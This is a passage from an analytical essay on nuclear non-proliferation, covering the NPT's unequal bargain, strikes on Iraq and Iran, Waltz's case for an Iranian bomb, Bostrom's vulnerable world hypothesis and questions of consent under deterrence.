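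The treaty's own contribution is the hardest to measure, since many members never wanted the weapons and gave up nothing by signing. The best argument for it is that it reassures neighbours. Suppose ten capable countries would each prefer to stay unarmed, but would all build the bomb if any one of them did. If each has a 5% chance of starting a programme for its own reasons, the chance that at least one does is 40%, and on average four of the ten end up armed. If inspections cut each country's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one starts falls to 18% and the average to 1.8. A treaty that directly changes few countries' decisions can therefore still keep many from arming. The real effect was probably smaller, because one country's weapons have rarely led others to build their own. North Korea's tests have not led South Korea or Japan to arm, though this is partly because both are allied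 with the United States.

Alliances probably did most to restrain the countries best able to build nuclear weapons, while the treaty helped other countries trust each other and gave the United States a rule to cite. Nobody can separate these effects exactly, because they acted on the same countries at the same time.

The long nuclear peace arose among a few nuclear states, while a restriction kept most other countries from getting the weapons. Had Kennedy's higher figure come true, there would have been 300 pairs of nuclear states instead of 36, and many of those states would have been new to the weapons and some badly governed. The peace is therefore weak evidence of how that world would have fared. Supporters of deterrence can fairly reply that the restriction itself relied on deterrence. Japan could do without a bomb partly because American bombs protected it, so the record does not show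 how restriction would work without any nuclear threats behind it.

### Unequal rights

The bargain's most obvious drawback is that it gives five countries a right it denies to the rest. Hatz notes that critics accuse the nuclear regime of dividing countries into a privileged club and everyone else, and that they expect proposals to control AI through a few advanced states to do the same. Article VI was supposed to make the inequality temporary. But the nine nuclear states still had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to figures from a Stockholm research institute that Geo News quotes, and the United States and Russia owned 90% of them.

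New START, the last treaty limiting those two arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Three months later, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York for their regular review and failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. They last agreed on one in 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026).

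The immediate dispute was over Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on inspected Iranian facilities. Negotiators had also dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START and any mention of removing nuclear weapons from the Korean peninsula.

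The failure doesn't end anyone's obligations. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames it on a single regional dispute, as in 2015 and 2022. It is a little reassuring that members still say they support the treaty, but the dispute was about whether the rules protect countries that accept inspections, which is central to the treaty's bargain. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found members still divided over the treaty's main parts, which are disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

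### Enforcement by force in Iraq

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors visited the site. The Security Council condemned the attack. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Her finding partly supports Waltz, who thought the strike had hardened Arab determination. Ending the programme took a war in 1991 and years of intrusive inspections.

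In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely because they believed it had hidden weapons of mass destruction. IAEA inspectors had returned four months earlier and reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear work. American investigators concluded in 2004 that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and that Iraq had no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The restriction had worked, but the invaders did not believe it had. Well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the violence that followed.

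Supporters of the 2003 Iraq war credit it with frightening Muammar Gaddafi into giving up Libya's nuclear programme that December. But in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their own nuclear weapons.

### The strikes on Iran

By June 2025 Iran, a member of the treaty, had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Weapons generally use uranium enriched to about 90%, and ordinary power reactors need far less than 60%. By the IAEA's yardstick, this was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran said its aims were peaceful.

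The Iranian site Tabnak's copy of an IAEA report, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), describes what followed. On 12 June the agency's board found that Iran had breached its inspection agreement by not cooperating fully since 2019 over undeclared nuclear material at several places. Israel began bombing the next day. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting stopped on 24 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement over in November.

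A second war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American and Iranian negotiators had been holding indirect talks on the nuclear programme in the weeks before, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran war timeline*. Iranian officials and state media said a strike on a girls' school killed at least 175 people, and several American outlets later reported that the US military had hit the school by mistake, according to Mint's *Iran War Timeline* (2026). Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) reports that the United States and Israel hit the enrichment plant at Natanz on 21 March.

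In June 2026 Iran agreed to dilute its highly enriched uranium in return for relief from sanctions, but by 8 July President Trump was calling the ceasefire "over" (WTOP News, *Is an Iran deal ‘over’ and war back on?*, 2026). In early December Iran was still closing the Strait of Hormuz to shipping and the United States was blockading Iranian ports. Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" (CBS News, *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*).

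The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be running, an achievement for anyone who wanted to delay an Iranian bomb. But the world also lost most of what it knew about the programme as a result. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites in November 2026, and that nobody had accounted for the highly enriched uranium. On 12 June 2025, Iran had told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began first. They have never seen the plant, and Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, says that its exact location remains unconfirmed.

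The bombing has also given Iran an argument for refusing inspections. In Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*, members of parliament complain of "structural discrimination" and say that accepting maximum supervision only helped enemies choose their targets. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and inspectors had complaints about Iran long before the bombing. But other governments can also conclude that inspections make a site easier to bomb, which would give even a country that is building nothing forbidden a reason to keep inspectors out.

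Israel's defence minister has since claimed that Iran is developing chemical weapons, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). He did not say where the programme was or how far along it was, and Iran denied the claim. The 2003 Iraq war is a reason to want inspectors on site before anyone acts on such a claim.

### Waltz's case for an Iranian bomb

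In *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb*, a 2012 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Waltz described three possible outcomes. Sanctions and diplomacy might persuade Iran to stop, it might stop just short of a bomb while staying able to build one quickly, or it might go ahead and test one. He preferred the third because he thought Israel's nuclear monopoly had made the Middle East unstable and a second nuclear state would restore a balance. He argued that Iran's rulers wanted to survive and would not give a bomb to terrorists they could not control. He also doubted that other countries in the region would follow, since Israel's far more threatening arsenal had not set off an arms race.

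The essay caused such an outcry that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, denounced the idea at the United Nations, as Merry recalls. Colin Kahl, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, replied more carefully, accepting that Iran's leaders were probably not suicidal. But he expected a nuclear Iran to support militant groups more boldly because it would feel safe from invasion. He thought the resulting crises with Israel could escalate out of control. Waltz believed that new nuclear states become more cautious once they realise they are targets, and gave China after 1964 as an example. Pakistan's record fits Kahl's argument better, although scholars dispute whether its bomb caused its behaviour.

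The later wars support Waltz's claim, made in his 2010 debate with Sagan, that nuclear weapons are "the only weapons capable of dissuading the United States from working its ...". The United States has attacked Iran in two successive years but has not attacked North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. Other differences between the two countries matter, including North Korea's artillery within range of Seoul, but a government comparing the two cases would find the contrast hard to ignore.

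The same events expose a gap in Waltz's argument. He compares a region with one nuclear state to a region with two, but says little about the transition between them. Suppose a country needs five years to build a bomb, and its rivals have a 20% chance of attacking in each of those years. It has only a 33% chance of finishing without a war. Even if the two nuclear states would remain at peace afterwards, two attempts out of three would lead to the kind of war that Waltz hoped to prevent. One could conclude that Israel and the United States should have held back, but with no authority above states, no one could have forced them to.

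### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Restrictions on nuclear technology have been bearable partly because the ingredients are rare and the factories are large, so inspectors can visit reactors and enrichment plants without searching people's homes. This was lucky, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if the ingredients were common and the factories small.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop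 individuals or small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that some would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

In his "easy nukes" case, physicists have found a way to make a nuclear explosion at home from common materials. If one person in a million would use it, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 such people. Police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight. Threats of punishment would do little to deter them, because many would expect to die anyway.

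The "safe first strike" case concerns powerful governments instead. A new technology lets a government destroy an enemy's forces without suffering retaliation, so even a government that wants peace has a reason to strike before the other does. Bostrom thinks the Cold War could have produced this situation if secure retaliatory forces had been harder to build.

For easy nukes, he proposes preventive policing thorough enough to intercept nearly anyone who starts to prepare an attack. For a safe first strike, he proposes global governance strong enough to hold states to an agreement. A world of many communities would need both remedies even against easy nukes, because one lax community could ruin the rest. If 10,000 communities each had a 99.99% chance of policing their own residents well enough, the chance that all would succeed would be about 37%.

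To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom sketches a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software screens the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He concedes that a government with this system could crush all opposition, and that building it creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism" even if its builders never intend to use it that way. A bad world government would also have no rivals to overthrow it, and its victims would have no foreign refuge. He therefore says that the hypothesis gives a reason for such powers, but that other reasons may outweigh it.

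Whether restriction is worth its risks depends on probabilities nobody knows. Suppose there is a 5% chance that easy nukes or something like them will appear this century, and that total surveillance would cut the chance of devastation in that event from 100% to 20%. Surveillance would then reduce the overall risk of devastation by 4 percentage points. If it also adds a 6% chance of permanent tyranny, it does more harm than good for anyone who thinks the two outcomes equally terrible. If the chance of easy nukes is instead 20%, the reduction is 16 points and surveillance looks worthwhile. Waiting for clear evidence of a black ball would avoid the danger of tyranny in the meantime, but Bostrom points out that the policing might take far longer to set up than the weapon takes to spread.

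### Who agreed to what

Defenders of mutual deterrence can claim a moral advantage because it forces nobody to disarm, while a global restriction binds communities that never agreed to it. This objection applies less to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, since countries may stay out, as India did, and members may leave. But in October 2026, Iran was still a member while its parliament prepared to debate withdrawal, and it had good reason to think that leaving would bring more bombing. A member's consent counts for less when leaving is so dangerous. A restriction on easily made nuclear weapons could not allow anyone to leave.

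Mutual deterrence has its own problem with consent. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that smoke from burning cities in a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could darken the sky enough to starve more than two billion people. Critics think the study assumes too much smoke, and the figure may be far too high. If it is even roughly right, Waltz was wrong to expect that a nuclear war between weaker states would spare most of the world. Farmers in Africa never agreed to that risk, and neither country's weapons protect them. Yarvin's residents can leave a realm they dislike, but moving to another patch would not protect them from a war that ruined harvests everywhere.

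Suppose two armed communities have a 0.5% chance each year of fighting a war that would also ruin a hundred other communities. Over fifty years, the chance of such a war is about 22%. Banning the two communities' weapons would coerce them but spare the other hundred this risk. Those hundred would probably want the ban, unless they feared its enforcer more than the war.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asked when people may forbid an activity that might harm others, such as driving by someone prone to seizures. He answered that they may if they compensate the person for the disadvantage. The nuclear bargain roughly follows this principle, with reactors and a promise of disarmament as the compensation, so the nuclear-armed states' failure to disarm weakens their right to forbid others the bomb. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil in exchange for security assurances that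 Russia and others signed in 1994, and Russia invaded it twenty years later.

Under mutual deterrence, the armed communities put bystanders at risk without compensating them. Nor could they promise to compensate them later, because a war that ruined everyone would leave nobody to pay or receive the compensation.
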